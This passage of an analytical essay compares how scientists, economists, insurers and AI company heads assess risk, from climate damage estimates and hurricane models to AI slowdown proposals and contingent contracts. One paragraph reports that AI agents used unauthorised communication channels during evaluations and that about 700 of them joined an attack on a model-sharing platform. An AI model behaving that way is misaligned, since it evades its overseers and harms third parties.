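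Even people who agreed about damage could have disagreed about the tax, because it also depends on how much the model discounts the well-being of future generations. Roughgarden and Schneider halved this discount rate in DICE, from 3 percent a year to 1.5 percent, which raised the recommended emission cuts by more than replacing the experts' best guesses of damage with their high estimates did. How much weight to give people born later is an ethical question, on which climate scientists have no more authority than economists or bankers.

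### What each discipline left out

The experts disagreed partly because they counted different kinds of losses. Those who expected large losses also tended to place more of them outside the standard national accounts, which omit most of the value of wild species and ecosystems. Nordhaus wrote that mainstream economists were confident that societies would adapt, while natural scientists worried about irreversible changes and unpredictable events such as a shift in ocean currents.

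One method in particular made economists' estimates low. Keen (2019), in *The mythical economic data on climate change*, criticizes studies that compare the incomes of warm and cool places today and assume that the same relationship will hold as the whole planet warms. If places that are 3 degrees warmer are 1 percent poorer, these studies conclude that 3 degrees of global warming would cost about 1 percent of output. This misses the effects of melting ice sheets and rising seas, because the difference in temperature between Chicago and Copenhagen causes neither. Keen applied a later version of Nordhaus's formula to a return to the last ice age, when glaciers covered Canada and much of northern Europe, and got a loss of about 6 percent.

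Keen is an economist and an openly hostile critic of his colleagues, and his test applies the formula well outside the temperature range Nordhaus designed it for. Even so, such an absurd result is a good reason to distrust the formula for large temperature changes in either direction.

Natural scientists probably gave too little weight to "the incredible adaptability of human economies" described in Nordhaus's article. A farmer can plant another crop, and a city has decades to move a power station. Studying ocean currents gives a scientist no special knowledge of what such changes cost.

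Two professions with different gaps in their knowledge can produce a better assessment together, but averaging their totals is a poor way to do it. Suppose an economist expects a loss of 2 percent after adaptation and ignores nature. An ecologist expects 13 percent, with 10 percent from ordinary output without adaptation and 3 percent from damage to nature. The average of their totals is 7.5 percent. Taking each part from the person who knows it better gives 2 plus 3, or 5 percent. The average includes only half of the damage to nature and half of the benefit of adaptation, which neither expert believes is right.

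### Later surveys found a smaller gap

In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University's law school, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. Skeptical Science's *95% consensus of expert economists* reports 365 respondents. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* reports that the respondents expected 3 degrees of warming by 2090 to cost about 10 percent of world output.

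That is almost seven times the 1.5 percent that Nordhaus's mainstream economists had expected from the same warming. However, economists who publish on climate change are more like his environmental economists, who had already expected 6.6 percent. Specialists' estimates may have risen by about half in two decades, or the earlier figure may have been unreliable because it came from three people.

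The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) later invited 2,169 economists to a larger survey, and 738 responded. They widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably exceed the costs. The two thirds who did not respond may be less worried about climate change than those who did.

Neither survey put the same questions to natural scientists, but the economist Robert Pindyck did in 2016. He wrote to 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change and its effects (Pindyck 2018, *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*). About a thousand replied, and 534 gave usable answers that were not extreme. They estimated how much lower world output would be in 2066 and in 2150 if governments did nothing more to cut emissions, and how likely various losses were. They also estimated how fast emissions would have to fall to make a loss of 20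 percent or more in 2066 very unlikely.

Pindyck used these answers to calculate a social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. He divided the value of avoiding the worst outcomes by the number of tonnes the world would have to cut. If avoiding them is worth $200 trillion today and requires a cut of a trillion tonnes, each tonne does $200 of harm. The first three rows below are averages of individual respondents' answers. For the last two, Pindyck fitted one curve to each profession's pooled probabilities.

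| | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely loss in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Cost per tonne, individual answers | $174 | $316 |
| Cost per tonne, pooled, extreme losses rarer | $149 | $200 |
| Cost per tonne, pooled, extreme losses more common | $348 | $270 |

Climate scientists were still more worried than economists, but their estimate for 2066 was only 1.4 times as high, and the two groups almost agreed about 2150. One likely reason is that Pindyck told all respondents to include indirect harm such as damage to ecosystems, illness and social unrest, so both groups were supposed to count the same things. The samples were also far larger than in 1994.

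The last two rows weaken the claim that scientists' beliefs imply a higher cost. They use the same answers and differ only in the shape of the curve fitted to them, but the economists' cost is lower than the scientists' with one curve and higher with the other. Both curves fit about equally well. Respondents' confidence affected the cost more than their profession did. Among those who were fairly sure of their probabilities, the pooled cost was only $108 to $138. Pindyck warns that some respondents may have misunderstood what counts as output, and that overestimates of small probabilities could have inflated all the results.

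Every cost in the table is several times the US government's figure at the time, which was about $40. That figure was too low by either profession's estimates.

### A hurricane model based on a few scientists

Most insurers could not wait for economists and scientists to agree on climate losses in 2090, because they sell most property policies for a year at a time. After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, they wanted to know how much hurricanes would cost them over the next few seasons. Many relied on Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a firm that simulates hurricanes and calculates the damage to insured buildings. Its clients included more than 400 insurers and other financial institutions, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper.

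Until then, RMS had assumed that hurricanes would strike as often as they had on average over the past century. In March 2006 it replaced that average with a forecast for the next five years. Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reports the firm's reason, which was that warm seas would keep hurricane activity high. RMS produced the forecast in four steps:

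1. In October 2005, four hurricane experts discussed how active the next five years would be.
2. RMS combined their views with statistical analysis to set new rates for the US coast. These were 20 to 35 percent above the long-term average, depending on the strength of the storm.
3. RMS's own climatologists decided where on the coast the additional hurricanes would arrive.
4. The firm ran its damage model with the new rates.

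The expected annual loss rose by 40 percent in Florida and along the Gulf coast, more than the largest increase in the number of storms. If a storm of a given strength did the same damage as before, the experts' storm totals alone could not have raised the loss that much. RMS must have assigned a disproportionate share of the additional storms to these places or changed something else in the model.

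One of the four experts, James Elsner, later disagreed with RMS about how activity over the ocean translates into landfalls in each region. RMS replied, in Digital Insurance's *RMS Reacts to Charges of Faulty Cat Models*, that it had asked all four to approve its press release and a technical paper, and that none had challenged the regional rates. An RMS director, Joshua Darr, told The Royal Gazette that the firm had built on the experts' opinion with its own model and historical data, and that Elsner had missed the next panel because he was working for a competitor. That Elsner also had a commercial connection does not make his objection wrong. The experts had supplied a forecast for the whole coast, but homeowners in Florida paid according to a regional figure from RMS.

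RMS held a second panel in October 2006, this time with seven scientists, and showed them a range of statistical models. The scientists supported almost the same forecast as before. Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006) gives the new increases in expected loss as 40 percent on average for the Gulf coast, Florida and the Southeast, and 25 to 30 percent further north.

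Roger Pielke, a political scientist who took part in another RMS panel in 2008, considered the method biased and its result predetermined. Pielke (2010) does not dispute that the participants were experts, but a panel of experts can still add very little. Suppose a firm presents five models, which predict 10, 20, 30, 30 and 40 percent more hurricanes than average, and asks experts to divide their confidence among them. If they spread it at random, the result will be close to 26 percent, the average of the five predictions. The choice of models would then largely determine the forecast, even with a larger panel.

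### Who paid for the higher estimate

Pielke quotes a newspaper investigation that found the new RMS model created an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they needed. Insurers raised premiums and cancelled policies for five years to try to close the gap, and property insurance in Florida reached record prices. RMS said the change to its model was the product of scientific consensus.

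If the expected hurricane loss on a house is $1,000 a year, a 40 percent increase raises it to $1,400. An insurer that still charges $1,000 when the true figure is $1,400 could go bankrupt after a bad season, whereas homeowners pay for most of the error if it charges $1,400 when the true figure is $1,000. Insurers therefore had an honest reason to prefer the higher estimate as well as a profit motive, although the higher estimate also required them to hold more money in reserve.

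Insurers readily adopted an estimate of hurricane risk above the historical average because they could charge for the risk. DuPont had also changed its view of CFCs when regulation looked likely to create a profitable market for substitutes. The insurers' behavior doesn't fit the obstruction argument, which assumes that businesses underestimate risk. Higher premiums may discourage people from building on the coast, but they are not the same as collective action because they don't reduce the number of hurricanes.

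### The quiet years that followed

No hurricane struck the United States in 2006, a season Canadian Underwriter (2006) calls "docile", but RMS kept its forecast. In a presentation to US insurance regulators, RMS (2007) cited a strong expert consensus that Atlantic hurricane activity would stay high for at least ten years, and argued that the simple long-term average was no longer appropriate.

Over the five years of the original forecast, from 2006 to 2010, four hurricanes made landfall in the United States: Humberto in 2007, and Dolly, Gustav and Ike in 2008. None struck Florida. The long-term average is about 1.7 landfalls a year, or 8.5 in five years, and a rate 25 percent higher would mean 10.6.

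Hurricane landfalls vary so much from year to year that a low count could be due to chance. If landfalls occur at random, the probability of four or fewer in five years is about 7 percent at the historical rate and 2 percent at RMS's higher rate. A total of exactly four is about three times as likely at the historical rate as at the higher one. Someone who considered the two rates equally plausible in 2005 should therefore have been about 77 percent confident in the historical rate by the end of 2010. This is clear evidence against RMS's rate, though the historical rate would also have overestimated the number of landfalls.

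The scientists' broader forecast did better, as the Atlantic remained active. In 2010 alone it had twelve hurricanes, none of which reached the United States at hurricane strength. The forecast was wrong about how many hurricanes would reach the coast, which was close to the point on which Elsner disagreed with RMS. Chance may explain much of this error, since a small shift in the winds can steer a whole season's storms away from land.

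### A formula for central banks

Bank loans last much longer than insurance policies, so central banks want to know how climate change could affect the economy over decades. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios to help estimate this. The fifth version of its long-term scenarios uses a formula from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024).

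The paper came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) and appeared in *Nature* in April 2024. According to the press release, quoted in Pielke's critical article *Too Big to Fail* (The Honest Broker, 2025), the world was already committed to losing 19 percent of its income by 2050, even if it cut emissions drastically at once. The press release put this loss at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 degrees. If the losses to 2050 will happen anyway, cutting emissions can only reduce later losses, so the comparison is not a reason to cut emissions, although it is easily mistaken for one.

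Kotz and colleagues estimated how temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth in regions around the world. Such estimates depend heavily on how long the harm from a bad year lasts. Suppose that every year is hot enough to reduce output by 1 percent. If the economy recovers fully from each loss by the next year, output stays 1 percent lower than it would have been. If it never recovers, the losses accumulate to about 22 percent after 25 years. If each loss lasts ten years, they level off at just under 10 percent. NGFS (2025) gives two reasons for choosing the paper's formula. The paper treats the effects as neither purely temporary nor permanent, and the formula covers other aspects of weather besides average temperature.

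### Uzbekistan and the neighbours

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. In one, the economist Solomon Hsiang and two colleagues found that the result depended on one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data for the late 1990s contained errors. When they left Uzbekistan out, the projected loss by 2100 with high emissions fell from 62 percent to 23 percent. Hsiang described a loss of about 60 percent as "off the chart", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not*.

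One small country can do this because these statistical methods give great weight to extreme values. If output falls by 1 percent in 99 regions during a hot year, but a faulty record shows a fall of 90 percent in a hundredth region, the average fall is 1.89 percent, so a single error nearly doubles the estimate.

The other critique, by Christof Schötz, a Potsdam colleague of the three authors, concerned uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share their weather and often their economic troubles, so, like estimators with correlated errors, they do not provide independent evidence. If 1,600 regions behave like 100 independent clusters, the true margin of error is four times as wide as the one calculated by treating every region as independent.

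Kotz and colleagues broadly accepted both criticisms. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) announced a public, corrected analysis. Its central estimate of mid-century damages fell only slightly, from 19 to 17 percent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for review.

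The dispute over what remains of the result is not between economists and climate scientists. In a statement to Retraction Watch (2025) and in PIK (2025), the authors maintain that their main conclusions still agree with the wider literature, including that climate change does substantial economic harm. Schötz said that the paper adds no evidence of such harm and cannot support reliable projections. These positions are partly compatible, because other studies can show that warming does economic harm even if this one does not. The small change in the central estimate also supports the authors less than it appears to, because they reached 17 percent after adjusting their method as well as correcting the data, and no outside reviewers had yet approved the new version.

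### How the central banks responded

The NGFS put a warning on its website when the critiques appeared in August 2025. On the day the paper was retracted, it told users to take the retraction into account when interpreting its scenarios, but it did not withdraw them. It pointed out that the scenarios are not forecasts and that many of its results did not depend on the paper, including those of its short-term scenarios and nearly all its estimates of what moving away from fossil fuels would cost. It promised a new method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific committee to advise on them.

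The NGFS had already disclosed that the formula left out sea-level rise and tipping points, which would make losses larger, and future adaptation, which would make them smaller. The formula came from a climate institute's paper, which had some of the same omissions as the economists' early estimates. Neither the NGFS nor its users could know whether the omitted effects would cancel out.

Adopting one formula for everyone also created a risk that supervisors would mistake agreement among banks for evidence that the estimate was right. If twenty banks use the same estimate of climate damage, they share its error. Supervisors want a common scenario because it makes banks' results comparable, but the NGFS could have kept that advantage by publishing results for several formulas side by side.

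The timing shows how hard it is for users to protect themselves. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, writes that *Nature* had known of the flaw for more than 18 months. If so, the journal knew by mid-2024, before the NGFS released the scenarios that November. Central banks had only a peer-reviewed paper to go by. *Nature* had corrected the paper in July 2024, but only to fix some percentages that had appeared as decimals.

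### What outsiders could check

Critics found the error about Uzbekistan because they could repeat the calculation. Kotz and colleagues had deposited supporting material for the paper in a public archive, so Hsiang and his colleagues could remove one country at a time and see how the result changed. They didn't need permission or a different view of climate change to do this. Kotz and colleagues could then test the objection and concede it.

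RMS's critics had much less information. The firm described its procedure but kept its model proprietary, so outsiders could only question the choice of experts and wait to compare the forecasts with actual hurricanes. Nordhaus's survey falls in between. His table of individual answers let Roughgarden and Schneider calculate the effect of trimming, but nobody could check why one respondent expected a loss of 21 percent and another expected none.

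This suggests a limit to the robustness argument. A second group improves an estimate most reliably when it can inspect how the first group made it. Adding the second group's opinion without that inspection helps only if the two groups' errors happen to offset each other. The second group also needs access early. The critiques of the Potsdam paper appeared after *Nature*'s reviewers and the central banks had accepted it.

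None of these cases gives an assessor grounds for trusting one profession over the other. Early economic models probably understated the damage from large warming because they omitted much of it. RMS's panel of hurricane scientists supported a forecast that missed the actual number of landfalls by more than the old average did. The Potsdam researchers claimed far more precision than their data allowed, as an economist and another Potsdam researcher showed. Weighting experts by their tested accuracy could help with hurricane forecasts, which can be checked after each season, but nobody can yet check a forecast of world output in 2090.

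A bank can still use loss estimates that nobody can check against outcomes, provided it sees the whole range. The revised Potsdam estimates of lost world output by 2050 range from 6 to 31 percent, with a central figure of 17 percent. A bank with enough capital to survive a 6 percent loss but not a 31 percent loss would not see that it could fail if it were given only the central figure.

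## Artificial intelligence: researchers and company heads

Researchers have hardly any past cases against which to check forecasts of catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the heads of several AI companies agreed with worried researchers that the technology was advancing too quickly, yet their companies kept competing. AI is therefore a test of whether a shared sense of urgency is enough to produce collective action.

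### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The participants rated the risks and gave reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw how everyone had answered and why, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

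For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once for a future in which companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Under business as usual, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

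| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These figures are less alarming than they look, because the study defined catastrophe broadly. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas, such as a global loss of privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so an expert who put the chance of catastrophe from a risk at 20 percent was not necessarily predicting mass death. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths,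 produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

The probabilities of the 18 risks also cannot simply be added up. If each risk had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>) if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if they all depended on the same event. The study did not collect estimates of the combined probability, and it describes the risks as probably correlated.

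The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Some participants nominated themselves, and only 20 percent of those the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. The panellists also disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, which the averages don't show. Some expected serious harm by 2030 from AI pursuing its own goals, while others thought the idea implausible for current kinds of AI.

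### Academics, industry and the Forum's panel

The study does not compare academics with people in industry. Of the 227 experts whose employer it lists, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. About 44 percent of the panel claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If the same share applied to the nine, only about four of them would have rated that risk, too few for a comparison. The nine were not necessarily executives either.

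Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey that separated academics from people in industry, though it asked about training data instead of danger. Among people in the AI industry, 25 percent would let companies train models on any publicly available material, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academics who study AI agreed with the public, and were even more likely than the public to want companies to get creators' explicit permission. The groups differed on a question in which industry had a direct financial interest. Nobody appears to have asked company heads and researchers the same question about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

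The World Economic Forum's survey for 2026 covers a wider group of leaders and experts. Its respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th of 33 risks over two years but 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. They may have thought the danger was far off. The Forum suggests they may also have counted part of it under other risks, such as misinformation, which they ranked 2nd over two years, and cyber insecurity, which they ranked 6th. Someone who feared AI propaganda, for example, could have scored misinformation as severe and AI as mild. The low two-year rank is therefore weak evidence of complacency.

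### Researchers disagree with one another

Differences among researchers are at least as large as any known gap between researchers and company heads. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their average, about 50 percent, would be closer to the truth than either estimate only if the true chance were between about 25 and 75 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a view that people who give such numbers are reporting a "gut feeling".

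Larger surveys do not settle the matter:

- The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half said 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.
- A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member's account of the results, suggests that they are not.
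- The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

These results can be compatible. A researcher might give extinction a 5 percent chance, worry more about fraud or surveillance, and still expect AI to do more good than harm. The results also depend on who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential threat. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates researchers' concern.

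Researchers also disagree about whether to slow AI development. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40 percent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, apparently citing the same poll. If so, more than a tenth wanted to stop it altogether. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* contrasts two researchers interviewed by the magazine WIRED. Yoshua Bengio wants a slowdown so that society can prepare safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, and she is more concerned about companies putting unreliable AI into nuclear operations.

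### Company heads call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay arguing that companies should improve AI more slowly when safeguards cannot keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that in 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make it safer.

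Several rivals agreed with him, at least in general terms.

| Company head | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down when safeguards fall behind, and put limits into law |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Said the essay pointed to the "right path forward"; wants an industry body to test models and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown |
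| Elon Musk, xAI | Wrote "Dario is right"; wants rivals to review one another's models before release |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary |

ETV Bharat, which reported Zuckerberg's comments, adds that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He could therefore accept that one model needed more work without agreeing that all companies should slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman and Musk did not endorse all of Amodei's plan either. The plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and international coordination that includes authoritarian governments. Altman promised to adopt the first.

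Hassabis is himself a Nobel-winning scientist, and some of the sharpest criticism of the companies came from their own researchers, so the division was not simply between science and business. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes".

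On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These provisions concern how a company supervises its work rather than how fast it develops AI. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

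Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei also asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to pace the most advanced AI.

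A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's plan would instead control how quickly AI improves.

### Why companies that agree may still race

The clearest sign of continued racing is Google's release schedule. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the second essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay. But the release dates do not show how fast Google was working on its next models, and it may have trained the four it released before September.

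An outside group said in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Much of that acceleration could have come before Amodei's first essay.

Even if everyone agreed about the danger, each company would still have a reason to keep racing. Suppose four companies are worth $1 trillion each, and if they all race, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that would wipe them all out. Each company that slows down lowers this chance by 2.5 percentage points and loses $50 billion in business. The lower risk is worth only $25 billion to a company that slows alone, so it is better off racing. If all four slow down, the risk falls to 10 percent, which is worth $100 billion to each company and more than makes up for the lost business.

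Perception still matters in this example. A company head who thought that slowing down would lower the risk by 6 percentage points instead of 2.5 would do it alone, because the reduction would be worth $60 billion to the company. Losses to everyone else, which the companies leave out of the calculation, matter too. If the catastrophe would cost others $10 trillion, one company's slowdown would be worth $250 billion to them.

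The experts in the MIT study rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and the developers of general-purpose AI as less vulnerable, but held these developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that a developer that slows down bears the burden itself, while society gets most of the benefit. The study's summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommends rules with enforcement.

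Anthropic's waiting period fits this account. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore accepting on its own less than a quarter of the delay it thinks every company should accept. Amodei also called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of six weeks would halve the lead of a company whose nearest rival is three months behind.

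Nobody knows how much slowing AI development would be enough. AI companies could therefore agree that the risk is serious and still have no shared target, like the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment that did not know the threshold.

### Strategy, timing or a slow start

Some critics think the company heads' warnings serve their companies. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch, in which case a slower race could suit the companies' finances. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military uses while executives get rich. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that rules designed for companies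 with large legal teams would let incumbents shut others out. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco doubts that the companies are serious about slowing down.

A company can have a commercial motive and still be right about the danger. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the ozone layer was in fact thinning. Sacrifices would be better evidence of a company's sincerity than essays, and Anthropic's delay is one, though it is hard to judge how much the company gave up. Smaller-scale research continued and, by Amodei's account, made up for part of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. New shareholders might dislike a late product, but they might also welcome a company that looks less likely to cause a disaster.

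Company heads may also agree about the danger and disagree about when it will arrive. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, found in 2026 that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, AI without enough safeguards could direct swarms of agents (programs that act on their own) capable of taking over large parts of the internet. Someone who accepts both statements could reasonably want to slow down now, while someone who expects the same ability in ten years could reasonably wait. Amodei's own change of mind since 2023 was about timing. The choice of what evidence should trigger a slowdown is therefore as important here as it was for TEPCO.

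It is also too early to say that coordination has failed. Only eleven weeks passed between Amodei's two essays, whereas governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year after DuPont began to support a treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, and Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. But the ozone negotiators dealt with only a few large producers and could use a trade ban to put pressure on countries outside the treaty. A limit on American companies alone would leave out Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

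### What insiders and outsiders know

Company insiders see models before anyone else and know what happens in tests that the public never hears about. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised communication channels during cybersecurity evaluations. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, later investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An academic could have argued beforehand that agents might cooperate this way, but showing how it happened required access to the company's records.

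Insiders also know how well a company protects its models. UA.News reports that Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. An outside assessor who estimated the risk of model theft a year earlier would probably not have known how many vulnerabilities there were.

Scientists outside AI companies know more than the companies do about the settings where harm would occur. A biologist can judge whether an AI's instructions would shorten the work of making a dangerous pathogen, and a nuclear engineer can judge what happens when a control system fails. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom Mediafax cites, expects AI to give cyberattackers a temporary advantage because defenders need time to adapt. Estimating how long that advantage would last requires knowing how quickly hospitals and banks repair their systems, which an AI company may not know. Outside scientists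 can also name hazards that an AI company has little reason to emphasise, such as the concentration of power in AI companies.

These differences support the robustness argument if each side can examine the other's evidence. Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, which would let them check a company's claims as Hsiang and his colleagues checked the Potsdam calculations. How much this improves risk assessment outside the company depends on what the evaluators may publish. If they could report only to the company, its managers would learn more about the risk, but rival companies, regulators and outside scientists would not.

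## Agreements between parties who disagree about a risk

Agreeing about a risk does not guarantee joint action. In 2026 the heads of most leading AI companies agreed that the technology was moving too fast, but they kept competing. Joint action is also possible without agreement about the risk, as in 1987, when DuPont and the EPA backed the same ozone treaty while disagreeing about how dangerous CFCs were. This suggests that scientists and business leaders don't need to persuade one another before acting together. They need terms that both can accept, and one option is to make the terms depend on what happens later.

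### Contracts that depend on the outcome

A contingent contract leaves some of its terms open until an uncertain event settles them. Companies routinely use them, for example to tie a chief executive's pay to the share price. Kray, Lind and Thompson describe a contingent agreement as a bet that builds on negotiators' different expectations.

Suppose a chemical firm wants a town's permission to build beside a river. The site is worth €4 million more to the firm than the next best one, but a flood there could wash chemicals into the town and cause €20 million of damage. The town puts the chance of such damage at 30 percent, and the firm puts it at 5 percent. The town wants at least its expected loss of €6 million in advance, and the firm will pay at most €4 million, so no fixed payment satisfies both. Instead, the firm could promise to pay the full €20 million if the damage occurs. It would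 expect the promise to cost €1 million, and the town would recover its whole loss.

The disagreement makes this deal possible. If the firm also put the chance at 30 percent, the promise would cost it €6 million on average and it would build elsewhere. Unlike a questionnaire, the offer tests whether the firm believes its stated estimate, because a firm that claims 5 percent but privately believes 30 would expect to lose money by signing.

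To pay, the firm must still have €20 million when the flood comes. Japanese law required TEPCO to have cover for only a small fraction of what the Fukushima accident cost. After a global disaster, there might be nobody left who could pay. For risks like that, an agreement has to depend on something people can observe before the disaster happens.

### A carbon tax that follows the temperature

McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, proposed such an agreement for climate change. Ross McKitrick is an economist and a prominent critic of mainstream climate science. Under his rule, the tax on each tonne of emissions, in US dollars, would be

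tax = 20 × *A*,

where *A* is the temperature of the tropical troposphere, in degrees Celsius above its average for 1979 to 1998. The tropical troposphere is the lowest 15 kilometres or so of the atmosphere on either side of the equator. McKitrick chose it because climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm it sooner and more strongly than the surface. The government would average *A* over three years, update the tax annually and use the revenue to cut other taxes.

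Two research teams calculate this temperature from satellite data. In May 2007 the team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville put the three-year average at 0.18 degrees, and the company Remote Sensing Systems put it at 0.29. The mean of the two is 0.235, which gives a starting tax of $4.70.

Every further tenth of a degree would add $2. A sceptic could point to a rise of only 0.08 degrees in the previous decade, a rate that would add $1.60 per decade. According to McKitrick, the IPCC's projections implied a rise of 0.2 to 1.2 degrees per decade, which would add $4 to $24. The table extends these rates from 2007.

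| Expected warming per decade | Tax in 2027 | Tax in 2047 | Tax in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08°C (sceptic) | $8 | $11 | $20 |
| 0.2°C (lowest projection) | $13 | $21 | $42 |
| 1.2°C (highest projection) | $53 | $101 | $228 |

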